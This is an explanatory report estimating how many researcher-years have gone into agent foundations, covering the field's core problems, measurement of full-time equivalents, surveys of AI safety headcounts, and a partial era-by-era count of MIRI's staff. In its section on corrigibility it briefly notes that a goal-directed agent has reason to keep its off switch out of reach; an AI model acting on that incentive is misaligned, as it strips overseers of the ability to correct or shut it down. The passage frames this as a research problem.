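# How many researcher-years have been spent on agent foundations?

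## What counts as agent foundations, and what is a researcher-year?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they should reason and choose. An agent here is anything that picks actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a bacterium. Researchers study the subject to help with AI alignment, the problem of building an advanced AI that reliably does what its makers intend. It took shape as a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. It has since spread to small independent groups, a few universities and people working alone who publish on web forums.

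Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many researcher-years have gone into agent foundations. An estimate first has to define which work belongs to the field and what counts as a researcher-year, and then work from staff lists, headcounts, budgets and the recollections of the people involved.

### The three core problems

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. The classical theory of rational action, in which an agent works out what each action would lead to and takes the best one, fits him well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She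 is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can alter herself, and her own choice is part of the world she has to reason about.

Being part of the world it reasons about can cause trouble for an agent even when the choice is easy, as in the five-and-ten problem. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to maximize money. It has access to its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever the program takes. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

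Now let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose P had a proof. The program would find it and take the 5. That would make the first half of P true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, and the program does not take the 10. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this much about itself. Löb's theorem, from 1955, then closes the trap: a system that can prove "a proof of P would imply P" can prove P outright. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

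□(□P → P) → □P.

So with enough time, the program finds its proof and takes the $5. More time doesn't help, because the long search causes the mistake.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. For example, the definition of π determines the digit 10^100 places after the decimal point, but a sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it describes a reasoner who knows every consequence of every belief and would therefore give the true digit probability one.

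Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them whenever a proof comes in does not solve this problem, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, and the beliefs keep fluctuating instead of settling. The usual standard of sound belief, that no series of bets (a "Dutch book") can guarantee you a loss, fails too, because anyone who has worked out more consequences than you can find such bets. In 2016 Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed a weaker standard, logical induction, under which beliefs need only withstand bets that someone could compute quickly.

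Alignment-oriented decision theory studies how an agent should choose, with AI in mind. Much of it concerns agents that others can predict or copy, as they can with software. In one example, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, *p* is zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Never showing a card is therefore the better rule, but Alice will want to break it as soon as she sees a low card. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier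 self would have committed it to do, so Alice never shows her card. This requires the earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

The card game led back to embeddedness, which is typical. Demski and Garrabrant treat decision theory and logical uncertainty as parts of embedded agency. Adding up separate totals for each problem could therefore count the same year more than once. Someone who spends 2018 on updateless reasoning under logical uncertainty has spent one year, even though it could be credited to any of the three problems.

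### Researcher-years, FTE and headcount

A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year. Government statisticians use much the same unit, the full-time equivalent (FTE), and most of them follow the Frascati Manual of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the OECD's *Main Definitions and Conventions for the Measurement of Research and Experimental Development* (1994), a summary of the manual, one FTE "may be thought of as one person-year". Statisticians use this unit because counting only the staff of research establishments misses university teachers and others who do research alongside other work, while counting everyone who does some research overstates the effort. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), defines FTE as hours spent on research divided by the hours conventionally worked in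 the same period.

Write *f*(*i*, *t*) for the fraction of year *t* that person *i* gives to the field. The FTE in year *t* is the sum of these fractions over all people, and the accumulated researcher-years are the sum over all people and all years:

N = Σₜ Σᵢ *f*(*i*, *t*).

Headcount is the number of people whose fraction is above zero at one moment, and it can be a poor guide to N. For example, a field A in which three people work full time for 21 years accumulates 63 researcher-years. So does a field B that has one full-time researcher in its first year and doubles each year until it has 32 in its sixth. At the end, A has a headcount of 3 and B a headcount of 32. If B's researchers give only half their time to the subject, its headcount is still 32 but its total drops to 31.5, half of A's. Agent foundations has had few people for a long time, so it looks more like A, and comparing present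 headcounts will tend to understate its past effort.

We also have to choose who counts as a researcher. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, follows the current Frascati Manual and defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge or manage the projects that do so. This definition includes a research director but not an office manager or a fundraiser, which matters for a non-profit whose staff page lists them all together. Doctoral students who do research count, as they do for the OECD. Visitors and contractors complicate any headcount. Eurostat warns that some countries include external personnel and others leave them out, and the same problem arises at a small institute with research associates and summer fellows.

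Unpaid work is harder to classify, because much of agent foundations consists of forum posts that people wrote in the evenings. In Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)*, the definition valid until 2015 counts research outside normal hours only if it is paid. The OECD summary also counts research that individuals do on their own time and at their own expense, and includes it in the private non-profit sector. The OECD approach is better for agent foundations, since the question is how much thought the problems have received, regardless of who paid for it. The Finnish definition is still useful for converting hours into researcher-years, because it puts full-time work at about 35 hours a week, with four to six weeks of holiday. An amateur who spends five hours on the subject in each working week therefore contributes one seventh of a researcher-year per year.

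### Why the total matters

People want to know the total partly to judge how neglected the field is. If few researcher-years have gone into it, a newcomer may still find results that nobody has had time to look for, and an extra grant may buy more progress than it would in a crowded field. The total also helps in interpreting the field's slow progress. Agent foundations has some admired theorems but no finished theory of embedded agency, which could mean that the problem is close to hopeless or that hardly anyone has worked on it.

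How strongly a failure to solve a problem suggests that it is difficult depends on how many researcher-years went into it. As a crude model, suppose that a tractable problem is one that each researcher-year has an independent 1% chance of solving. The chance of having no solution after 100 researcher-years would be 37% (0.99^100), so failure would be only weak evidence against tractability. After 1,000 researcher-years, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000, and it would be unreasonable to keep calling the problem tractable in this sense. Real research doesn't have fixed odds, since later work builds on earlier work and the first few years may go into finding the right question, but failure after only a few researcher-years is still weak evidence of difficulty.

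### The narrow, middle and broad counts

The total depends on how broadly agent foundations is defined, so this report gives three counts. The narrow count includes only work on embedded agency, logical uncertainty and alignment-oriented decision theory. The middle count adds related theory of agency motivated by alignment. The broad count adds the closest academic work, whatever its purpose.

Two tests, purpose and subject, determine which counts include a piece of work. Work belongs in the middle count if the researcher had AI alignment in mind, and otherwise only in the broad count. Work in the middle count also belongs in the narrow count if it is about one of the three core problems rather than agency more widely. The table applies these tests to the cases people are most likely to disagree about.

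| Line of work | What it tries to do | Smallest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | Narrow |
| Tiling agents | Let an agent build or become a successor without losing its goals | Narrow |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Learn and act well when no hypothesis describes the world exactly | Middle |
| Natural abstractions | Explain which concepts different minds will share | Middle |
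| Corrigibility theory | Describe an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off | Middle |
| Causal models of agents | Define goals and incentives in terms of cause and effect | Middle |
| Universal AI (AIXI) | Define an ideal agent for every computable environment | Broad, with some papers in the narrow count |
| Academic decision theory | Say what a rational agent should choose | Broad, with some papers in the narrow count |

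Logical induction clearly counts as agent foundations. Tiling agents also count because they address a problem faced by Emmy, the agent in "Embedded Agency". She is made of parts she can rewrite, and she has to trust the reasoning of the agent that results.

It is less clear whether corrigibility belongs in the narrow count. Demski and Garrabrant list it among the open problems of embedded agency, next to the problem of trusting a successor, which is a reason to include it. But corrigibility can also be a problem for an agent that isn't embedded in its world. If a player like Alexei has a goal and his game contains an off switch, he has a reason to keep the switch out of reach. Much of the recent work is about what preferences would remove that reason, which is a question about agency in general.

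Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and a few collaborators, has the strongest case for moving from the middle count to the narrower one. Ordinary Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees only if the true world is among the learner's hypotheses. An embedded agent can seldom rely on that, a problem Demski and Garrabrant put first in their chapter on world-models. Kosoy instead lets each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions and has the agent prepare for the worst of them. The programme stays in the middle count because it aims more broadly, at a complete learning theory of agents, human and artificial, and an account of what it means for two of them to be aligned. A reader who thinks this too strict can move it, but should do so for every year.

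Natural abstractions is the research programme of John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Its hypothesis is that the world's structure leads very different minds to form much the same concepts. If so, one could find and read an AI's concept of a tree, or of human values. Embedded agents need such concepts because they cannot store the world in full detail. But Wentworth's aims go well beyond that need, as he says himself in a dispute that matters for the whole count.

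Causal models of agents pass the test of purpose. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an annual catalogue of research agendas, lists them under "Understanding agency" and includes Tom Everitt and Jonathan Richens among the names. Researchers first used them to design environments in which an AI has no incentive to defect. They belong in the middle count but not the narrower one, because they do not deal with self-reference or unfinished computation.

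Some work on universal AI belongs in the narrow count, and some only in the broad count. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, set out in his 2005 book, is an equation for an ideal agent. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a contrast because, like Alexei, it stands outside its environment, and no computer in that environment could run it. The general theory of AIXI therefore enters only the broad count. But Hutter has also written a paper with Cole Wyeth on how AIXI fails when it is part of its environment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) places that paper under agent foundations, so it belongs in the narrow count. This means each piece of work has to be sorted separately, and one person's year may have to be divided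 between the counts.

Academic decision theory divides in the same way. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick's 1969 paper. In the problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not also take a second, smaller prize. Hardly any of the philosophical literature was written with alignment in mind, so it goes in the broad count. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld do write with AI in mind. They study Newcomb-like problems and programs that can simulate each other before they choose, which is alignment-oriented decision theory under any reasonable definition. Even so, the entry for their group in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes a criticism, submitted by the group itself, that its theory of change is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". A yes-or-no test of purpose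 hides such differences in how closely work is aimed at alignment.

Such catalogues draw the boundaries of agent foundations too inconsistently for us to adopt theirs. The 2024 edition gives a separate entry to Alex Altair and four colleagues, who try to formalise notions such as "structure" and "agency". The 2025 edition, by Arb Research, lists all five under "Agent foundations", together with Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat. It also lists Eisenstat under natural abstractions and Demski under tiling agents, so adding up the people under several headings would count some researchers twice. The compilers spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025, and they say they are not specialists in most of what they cover. Their headings are still a good guide to who is active.

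### Did MIRI's years go into the same problem?

Even with the boundary fixed, two researcher-years inside it may not have been spent on the same thing. John Wentworth and Scott Garrabrant debated this in the comments on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021). Garrabrant co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and was the leading figure in MIRI's agent foundations work from 2017. Wentworth planned to clear up the basic confusions about agency first and then build an AI that learns human values, and he gave the plan better than even odds of working in time. The obvious objection is that MIRI had been attempting the first step for years without finishing it.

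Wentworth answered that MIRI had mostly been working on a different question, how to build an AI with certain desirable properties, and that this shaped its choice of problems. He wants a theory that covers bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks. In his view, nobody who wanted to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would begin with programs that search for proofs. Tiling is another of his examples. Someone interested in agents in general would treat an agent that copies itself as a first model of evolution, then add mutations and compare the result with biology. MIRI instead studied a proof system that proves things about its successor.

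Garrabrant disagreed. He divided MIRI's agent foundations work into three eras, under Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself, with an almost complete change of people at each transition. The three groups kept arriving at the same questions, which suggested to him that they had been studying agency in general all along. He said MIRI used proof-searching programs because they were the only agents anyone could prove things about at the time. In his view, researchers interested in a particular kind of AI would have rejected these programs as unrealistic, but MIRI accepted them because it did not much care what the agent was made of. He added that writing for publication had made the papers focus more on AI, and that he believed *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI at all before editing.

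Wentworth granted that some vision of a general theory lay behind all this work, but denied that finding the theory had been its main objective. He thought logical induction might belong to a general theory, though it would add little to what could be learned about a bacterium from older theorems. He saw the other results mostly as special cases, chosen because MIRI was preoccupied with reflection, the study of agents that reason about themselves. The main disagreement turned out to be whether reflection is the bottleneck. If it is, MIRI spent its years on the right problem, but Wentworth expects reflection to become much easier once the theory of simpler agents is in order.

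Garrabrant then wrote that MIRI's target was close enough to Wentworth's that MIRI's lack of progress should count at least as much as if it had done Wentworth's work for half as long. He did not think this was a large update, because he estimated that MIRI had averaged only about four public-facing researchers in the field over the previous decade. Wentworth's reply began, "This all sounds right."

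In terms of researcher-years, the proposal is a weight. If *n* people work for T years, they accumulate *n*T researcher-years. The same *n* people working on Wentworth's problem for half as long would accumulate *n*T/2. So each year of MIRI's work counts as half a year of his:

N(Wentworth's problem) = ½ × N(MIRI).

If the number of staff changes over the period, "half as long" is ambiguous, because the two halves of the period contain different amounts of work. The natural reading is to count every year at half weight. In the lottery model above, 100 researcher-years of failure would then be only as much evidence against Wentworth's project as 50 at full weight, and the chance of seeing such a failure on a tractable problem would rise from 37% to 61%.

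The figure of one half is an opinion, and both men had a stake in it. Garrabrant was defending the relevance of his own team's work, and he could speak from introspection about only the last of his three eras. Wentworth's optimism depends on MIRI's record being weak evidence. There are reasons to raise or lower the figure. Garrabrant said "at least", so one half is his lower bound. He also said the field drifted from reflection in 2014 to embeddedness and then to abstraction, which is Wentworth's own subject, so later years should count for more than earlier ones.

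The two agreed on a point that supports the opposite view. Wentworth expects that one can understand a bacterium's agency without fully understanding a human's, but not the reverse. If so, MIRI was attempting the harder problem, and failure at a harder problem is weaker evidence about an easier one.

The weight also applies only to Wentworth's question. As a measure of effort on embedded agency itself, a year that MIRI spent on it is a full year, and it appears as one in the narrow, middle and broad counts.

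## How are the researchers in a small field counted?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, and official research statistics don't cover specialities this small. To estimate a headcount, one can list the relevant organisations and estimate the staff of each, count the people who have written papers and forum posts, divide budgets by the cost of a researcher, or ask people who were involved at the time. Most published figures cover AI safety as a whole, and agent foundations is a small part of it. Counting its researchers involves the same problems, but with fewer people, mistakes are less likely to average out. For example, counting five researchers in a group of three gives a figure that is two thirds too high.

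### Lists of organisations

The most common method is to list every organisation in the field, estimate how many FTEs each has working on the subject, and add these up, along with an estimate for people who work alone. Stephen McAleese used this method for AI safety in 2022 and 2025.

The 2022 survey ranked its sources by reliability. An organisation's own page of researchers came first, followed by information from people who worked there, the authors listed on its publications and posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee numbers. Each row of the survey's table has a best guess and a 95% range. The guesses for technical research add up to 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558. The survey estimated that another 86 people worked in governance and other non-technical research.

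McAleese added up the lowest figures from every row to get the bottom of that range, and the highest figures to get the top. The true total would be at either end only if all 22 rows were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and combining them in the usual way (the square root of the sum of squares) gives a range of about 200 to 375. The right range is probably wider than this but narrower than McAleese's, because some errors have a common cause. For example, someone who defines safety research too loosely will overcount at every company.

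The largest row, "Other", has 80 people, with a range of 15 to 150. It covers independent researchers such as John Wentworth, students, and participants in training programmes. This row is the least certain, yet it makes up 29% of the total and probably includes many of the people who work on agent foundations.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese lists 70 organisations that do technical work, with a total of 629 FTEs. Three of them had closed, which leaves 604 active FTEs. His first version gave 620, before a commenter noticed that Apart Research was listed twice. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made "an intuitive guess". At the large AI companies he tried to count only teams that work full time on safety, and got 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Commenters found these numbers surprisingly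 small, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40. McAleese accepted that his numbers could be too low, since he leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time.

The 2025 list has no "Other" row and, apart from a few named individuals, omits people who work alone. Its total of 604 is therefore not directly comparable with the 2022 total of 277, which falls to 197 without "Other".

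### From one year's headcount to researcher-years

To get researcher-years from a headcount, we also need to know how many people there were in every earlier year. McAleese did not look these numbers up. He modelled them, and he used a different model each time. In 2022 he let each organisation grow in a straight line from zero at its founding to its present size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. For an organisation that is T years old and has *n* researchers, the accumulated totals are

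straight-line growth: *n*T/2,

constant staff: *n*T.

The 2025 model therefore gives every organisation in the list twice as many researcher-years as straight-line growth would. For Google DeepMind, which has 30 people and was founded in 2010, it gives 450 researcher-years instead of 225. If the team had grown by 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted to the whole field, the total would be about 160.

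One commenter who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own estimate of about 50 for that year was too high. The source of the excess is in his table, where the five entries that existed by 2015 total 56 FTEs at their listed sizes, 30 of them at Google DeepMind. If we instead assume the five grew linearly, they had about 22 people in 2015, which fits the commenter's memory.

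Straight-line growth isn't always the better model, though. As McAleese pointed out, it fails for an organisation that grows quickly and then levels off. Both models also undercount researcher-years for a group that was once larger than it is now. The safest method for a small field is to find out who worked in it each year, which is practical for ten people but not for six hundred.

The change of model also complicates the growth figures. The 2025 list gives 386 people for 2022, far more than McAleese counted at the time. Another commenter noticed that the revisions always went upwards. He thought this was because each new survey finds people who had already been working for years, and he inferred that the latest one might still be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that the new model accounted for part of the increase.

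### Who is missing from the lists

McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself to estimate their size. An academic who works on technical safety objected that this counted the people at self-described AI safety organisations. Many university researchers work on safety more or less full time without using the label, and others split their time between safety and ordinary machine learning. The list also includes employees who don't work on safety, but the critic expected the omissions to outweigh them. McAleese fully agreed, and said he might add a category for the people he had missed.

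The list probably omits some Chinese research groups. Only one of its 70 entries is Chinese, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 alone, and that the groups doing this work are concentrated at universities.

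For agent foundations, the missing academics mainly affect the broad count. The narrow count includes only work done with alignment in mind, which few professors do without saying so. A list of organisations is more likely to miss the amateurs.

### AI Watch and the 80,000 Hours estimates

A database of named people avoids some of the guessing. AI Watch, which Issa Rice began in October 2017, records people, organisations and the positions that connect them. Rice says he has no firm rule for whom to include. He looks for original public work on AI safety, such as a paper, a blog post or a substantial comment. He also adds office managers and other general staff. When he can't tell which employees of an organisation work on safety, he adds them all.

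These choices inflate the count, but the database also has gaps. Rice lists individual researchers, former employees and interns as the people most likely to be missing. In 2022 a commenter on McAleese's survey complained that it had no entry for Wentworth. Many positions also lack start and end dates, which are hard to find, and without them a position can't be converted into researcher-years.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, based its first 2022 estimate on AI Watch. Benjamin Hilton judged what share of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He arrived at about 300 people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. About two thirds of them did technical research.

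In December 2022 Hilton replaced this with a figure of about 400 people (200 to 1,000), explained in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He made three estimates: one from AI Watch again, one from an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that allowed for relevant academic work, and one from McAleese's 2022 table with small changes.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
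|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech, with academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton then took the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three estimates), which gives 312 technical FTEs and 107 others, or roughly 400 in all. A geometric mean limits the influence of a single high estimate, and here the high estimate was the only one that tried to include academics properly. Its technical count is two to three times each of the others, so the decision about academics affects the total more than miscounting at any one organisation.

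Hilton excluded people who were still training for the work, engineers whose systems might be useful to safety researchers, and research on other risks from AI that could help indirectly. A commenter objected that many excluded researchers do work technically indistinguishable from the work he included. The same objection applies to using purpose to separate the middle count from the broad one.

He also estimated the number of support staff, with a mean of 770 and an interval of 2 to 2,357. The mean is nearly twice his number of direct workers, so counting everyone on a staff page as a researcher could seriously overstate how many there are. But the interval is too wide to justify using his ratio to correct a particular organisation's staff list.

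### Estimates for research agendas

McAleese puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people he counts at Anthropic come under interpretability. The annual shallow reviews divide the field by research agenda instead, which suits a subject whose researchers are scattered. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and the 2025 edition by Arb Research estimate the number of FTEs working on each agenda, often as a broad range.

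The compilers spend only an hour or two on each entry, so they can offer little more than an informed guess. For the 2025 edition they went through more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations and kept about 700, but the links don't show how many hours each researcher spends on the subject. They also made mistakes. The research company AE Studio reported that it had published nothing under the three titles listed as its outputs.

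Adding up the FTE estimates could count some people twice, as with the lists of names. It is also unclear what some estimates measure. The 2025 edition puts training models to behave as wanted at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", because the people who do it at AI companies are also improving the products.

These sources overlap, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. McAleese is one of the five people behind the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and Hilton's third estimate is McAleese's table with minor changes. If they all miss the same people, such as those who never post on the usual forums, comparing their totals won't reveal it.

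### Counting authors

To count authors, one collects the papers or posts on a subject over some period, removes duplicate names, and estimates how much of each author's time went into the work. The first two steps are easy to automate. McAleese used them in 2022 to count authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, and in Google DeepMind's safety publications.

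McAleese's first count of the forum included people he had already counted elsewhere. A commenter checked who had written the year's top posts and found that four or five of these people, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at organisations with their own rows in the table. McAleese then went through everyone who had posted in the previous six months and looked up each person by hand. About 80 belonged to none of the listed organisations, and they made up the "Other" row.

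That removed the double counting but left the question of time. McAleese found that posts on the forum roughly follow Lotka's law, an old regularity about scientific publishing. If C authors publish one item in a period, the number who publish X items is about

C / X^2.3.

With C = 80, this gives 80 authors with one post in six months, 16 with two and 6 with three. About 70% of authors would have posted just once. One of them may have spent all six months on that post and another a weekend. If half of 80 authors work full time on the subject and the rest spend a tenth of their time on it, they add up to 44 FTEs.

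Author counts also miss people who work without publishing, and they favour subjects in which papers are quick to write or have many co-authors. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, uses publications to measure how much of AI companies' research goes into safety. The analysis warns that its measure of publications is accurate but that it is doubtful how well publications reflect the research itself. Commenters pointed out that AI companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, so the published share can be far from the real one.

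### Dividing budgets by the cost of a researcher

Charities in many countries must publish their accounts, so a budget may survive from a year for which no staff list does. If an organisation spent B dollars in a year, a share *s* of that went on research, and one researcher costs *c* dollars a year including office space and support, then

FTE = *s*B / *c*.

A non-profit that spent $2 million, 60% of it on research, would have had six researchers if each cost $200,000, or twelve if each cost $100,000.

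The weak point in estimating headcount from spending is the cost per researcher. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an unsigned wiki, assumes $100,000 to $300,000 a year for junior safety researchers, including doctoral students, and $600,000 to $1.5 million for senior ones at leading companies and universities. These numbers are rough, but a fifteenfold spread is believable in a field that includes both students and employees of the richest AI companies. Dividing the spending of a small non-profit that pays modest salaries by the average cost across AI safety would give far too few people. The estimate should use the organisation's own costs for each year.

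Income is a poor substitute for spending, because an organisation may receive a large grant in one year and spend it over three. Budgets also leave out unpaid work. For agent foundations, they are most useful for checking a rough staff count at an organisation whose accounts are known.

### Asking insiders

People who worked in a field know things that staff pages don't record, such as who had actually moved on to another project. Garrabrant, for example, recalls that MIRI averaged about four public-facing researchers in agent foundations. That figure already excludes office staff and people on other projects, whom an outsider would need days to identify.

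To get researcher-years from such a statement, one has to establish which people the speaker meant and over what period, then multiply the average number of people by the number of years. The group and the period can both be unclear. "Public-facing", for instance, leaves out anyone whose work stayed private. Insiders also remember colleagues better than strangers, and many have a reason to make their field look neglected or thriving. An insider's figure is most useful when it contradicts a list, as the recollection of 2015 did, because the disagreement shows which assumption to check.

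### Headcounts of the whole field over time

In 2022 McAleese collected earlier figures for people working full time on technical AI safety. The table puts them next to the later counts.

| Year | Estimate | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Technical researchers | McAleese's 2022 collection |
| 2020 | About 50 | Technical researchers | McAleese's 2022 collection |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Technical researchers | McAleese's 2022 collection |
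| 2022 | 277 (99–558) | Technical researchers, including independents | McAleese's 2022 survey |
| 2022 | About 400 (200–1,000) | Technical, governance and advocacy | Hilton |
| 2025 | 604 | Technical FTEs at listed organisations | McAleese |

The field has clearly grown, but this table doesn't give a reliable growth rate. Much of the jump from fewer than 100 people in 2021 to 277 a year later is due to McAleese's more thorough search.

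No new count of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest is a count of company staff focused on making AI safe, from a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the number as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's figure six months earlier was 85 for the first three companies, with no entry for xAI. Hiring can't explain most of that difference. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, where McAleese had 15, and notes that Olson's definition of a safety role is unclear. It could include people who moderate content or write policy.

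Other recent figures are higher still. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the full-time workforce at 2,000 to 3,500. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has said that the organisation commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished. Todd is fairly confident, from his own knowledge of the field, that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment. That would be several times McAleese's figure, although Todd may be including support staff and part-timers.

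Trainees could account for some of the gap. One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. If each fellowship lasted three months, 2,000 fellows would contribute 500 researcher-years, nearly as many as everyone on McAleese's 2025 list. Hilton's rules would exclude fellows who were only learning.

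## How many researcher-years did MIRI spend?

MIRI spent roughly 50 researcher-years (plausibly about 30 to 80) on agent foundations between its founding in 2000 and the end of the programme in 2024. The team was small enough that we can go through its history in detail, instead of assuming a growth curve as McAleese did for whole organisations. We divide that history into Garrabrant's three eras because each presents a different difficulty in counting. Up to 2013, we have to separate research from outreach. From 2014 to 2016, we have to allow for people who joined partway through a year. From 2017, we have to separate agent foundations from other research that MIRI mostly kept private.

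### 2000 to 2013: one researcher and a lot of outreach

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, outlined the staffing of these years in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Yudkowsky worked alone until 2004. The organisation then grew, but by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, such as the Singularity Summit conferences and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on clear thinking. Research became the main activity only in early 2013.

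The outreach was deliberate. When people asked about its research progress, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, replied that it had put more work into building a movement than into cutting-edge research. It argued that three researchers could achieve more by creating a platform for 20 others to work on than by doing the research themselves. This may well have led to some of the later research, but time spent organising conferences doesn't count towards researcher-years on agency.

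Staff lists from this period are therefore little help, so we start from the research. Yudkowsky did most of it. His early papers were about what a friendly AI would have to be like and whose wishes it should follow, and that work is mostly outside the narrow count. Around 2005 he worked out a new decision theory. Between 2003 and 2009 he also worked on the design of a friendly AI that chooses actions by their consequences, some of the time with Marcello Herreshoff. Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay joined them for the summer of 2006. Herreshoff returned in the summer of 2009, partly to study how an agent could trust its successor despite Löb's theorem. De Blanc and Daniel Dewey wrote three somewhat technical papers, and in March 2010 MIRI held a workshop on decision theory. The workshop led to a productive mailing list, but most of the progress there came from people outside MIRI, such as Wei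 Dai.

Nobody recorded how many hours this took. If Yudkowsky gave a quarter of his time to agent foundations over the seven years from 2006 to 2012, that is 1.75 researcher-years. Three collaborators in the summer of 2006 and one in 2009, at three months each, add one more. The papers and the workshop might add 0.75, for a total of 3.5. If he gave it a third of his time up to 2002 and half from 2003 to 2005, those earlier years come to another 2.5.

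The fractions are guesses, and the research output can't settle them. Muehlhauser felt MIRI had made about as much public progress in 2013 as in all previous years combined. But he also thought that if unpublished work counts, Yudkowsky alone had done far more from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. The estimate for the years up to 2012 could be 1.5 researcher-years based on the published record, or 14 if Yudkowsky was thinking about agency most of the time.

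We know more about 2013. MIRI ended the year with five full-time staff, four in management and operations and one, Yudkowsky, in research. Alex Altair had also been a researcher there in the spring. MIRI ran five workshops that year, which 35 different researchers attended. Four of the workshops lasted one week and had 8 to 13 participants each, for 43 person-weeks in all. The other lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, only five of whom stayed throughout, so it adds between 15 and 36 person-weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, the total of 58 to 79 person-weeks is 1.3 to 1.7 researcher-years, including the time of MIRI's own staff. Adding about one researcher-year for the visitors, most of one for Yudkowsky and a few months for Altair gives about two for 2013.

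### 2014 to 2016: a growing team

Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined as full-time research fellows in April 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Another MIRI announcement puts Fallenstein's arrival in March, which would add only a twelfth of a researcher-year. Nine months each comes to 1.5 researcher-years, and adding half of Yudkowsky's time brings the 2014 total to two researcher-years.

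At first sight 2015 looks like a year of six researchers. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes a research team that doubled from three people to six. But most of the new fellows arrived late. Only Patrick LaVictoire, who started in March, was there for most of the year. Jessica Taylor started in August, Andrew Critch a month later and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares, meanwhile, left research to become executive director. If he did research for the first five months, and Yudkowsky again gave half his time, the total is

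1 (Fallenstein) + 0.83 (LaVictoire) + 0.42 (Taylor) + 0.33 (Critch) + 0.08 (Garrabrant) + 0.42 (Soares) + 0.5 (Yudkowsky) ≈ 3.6.

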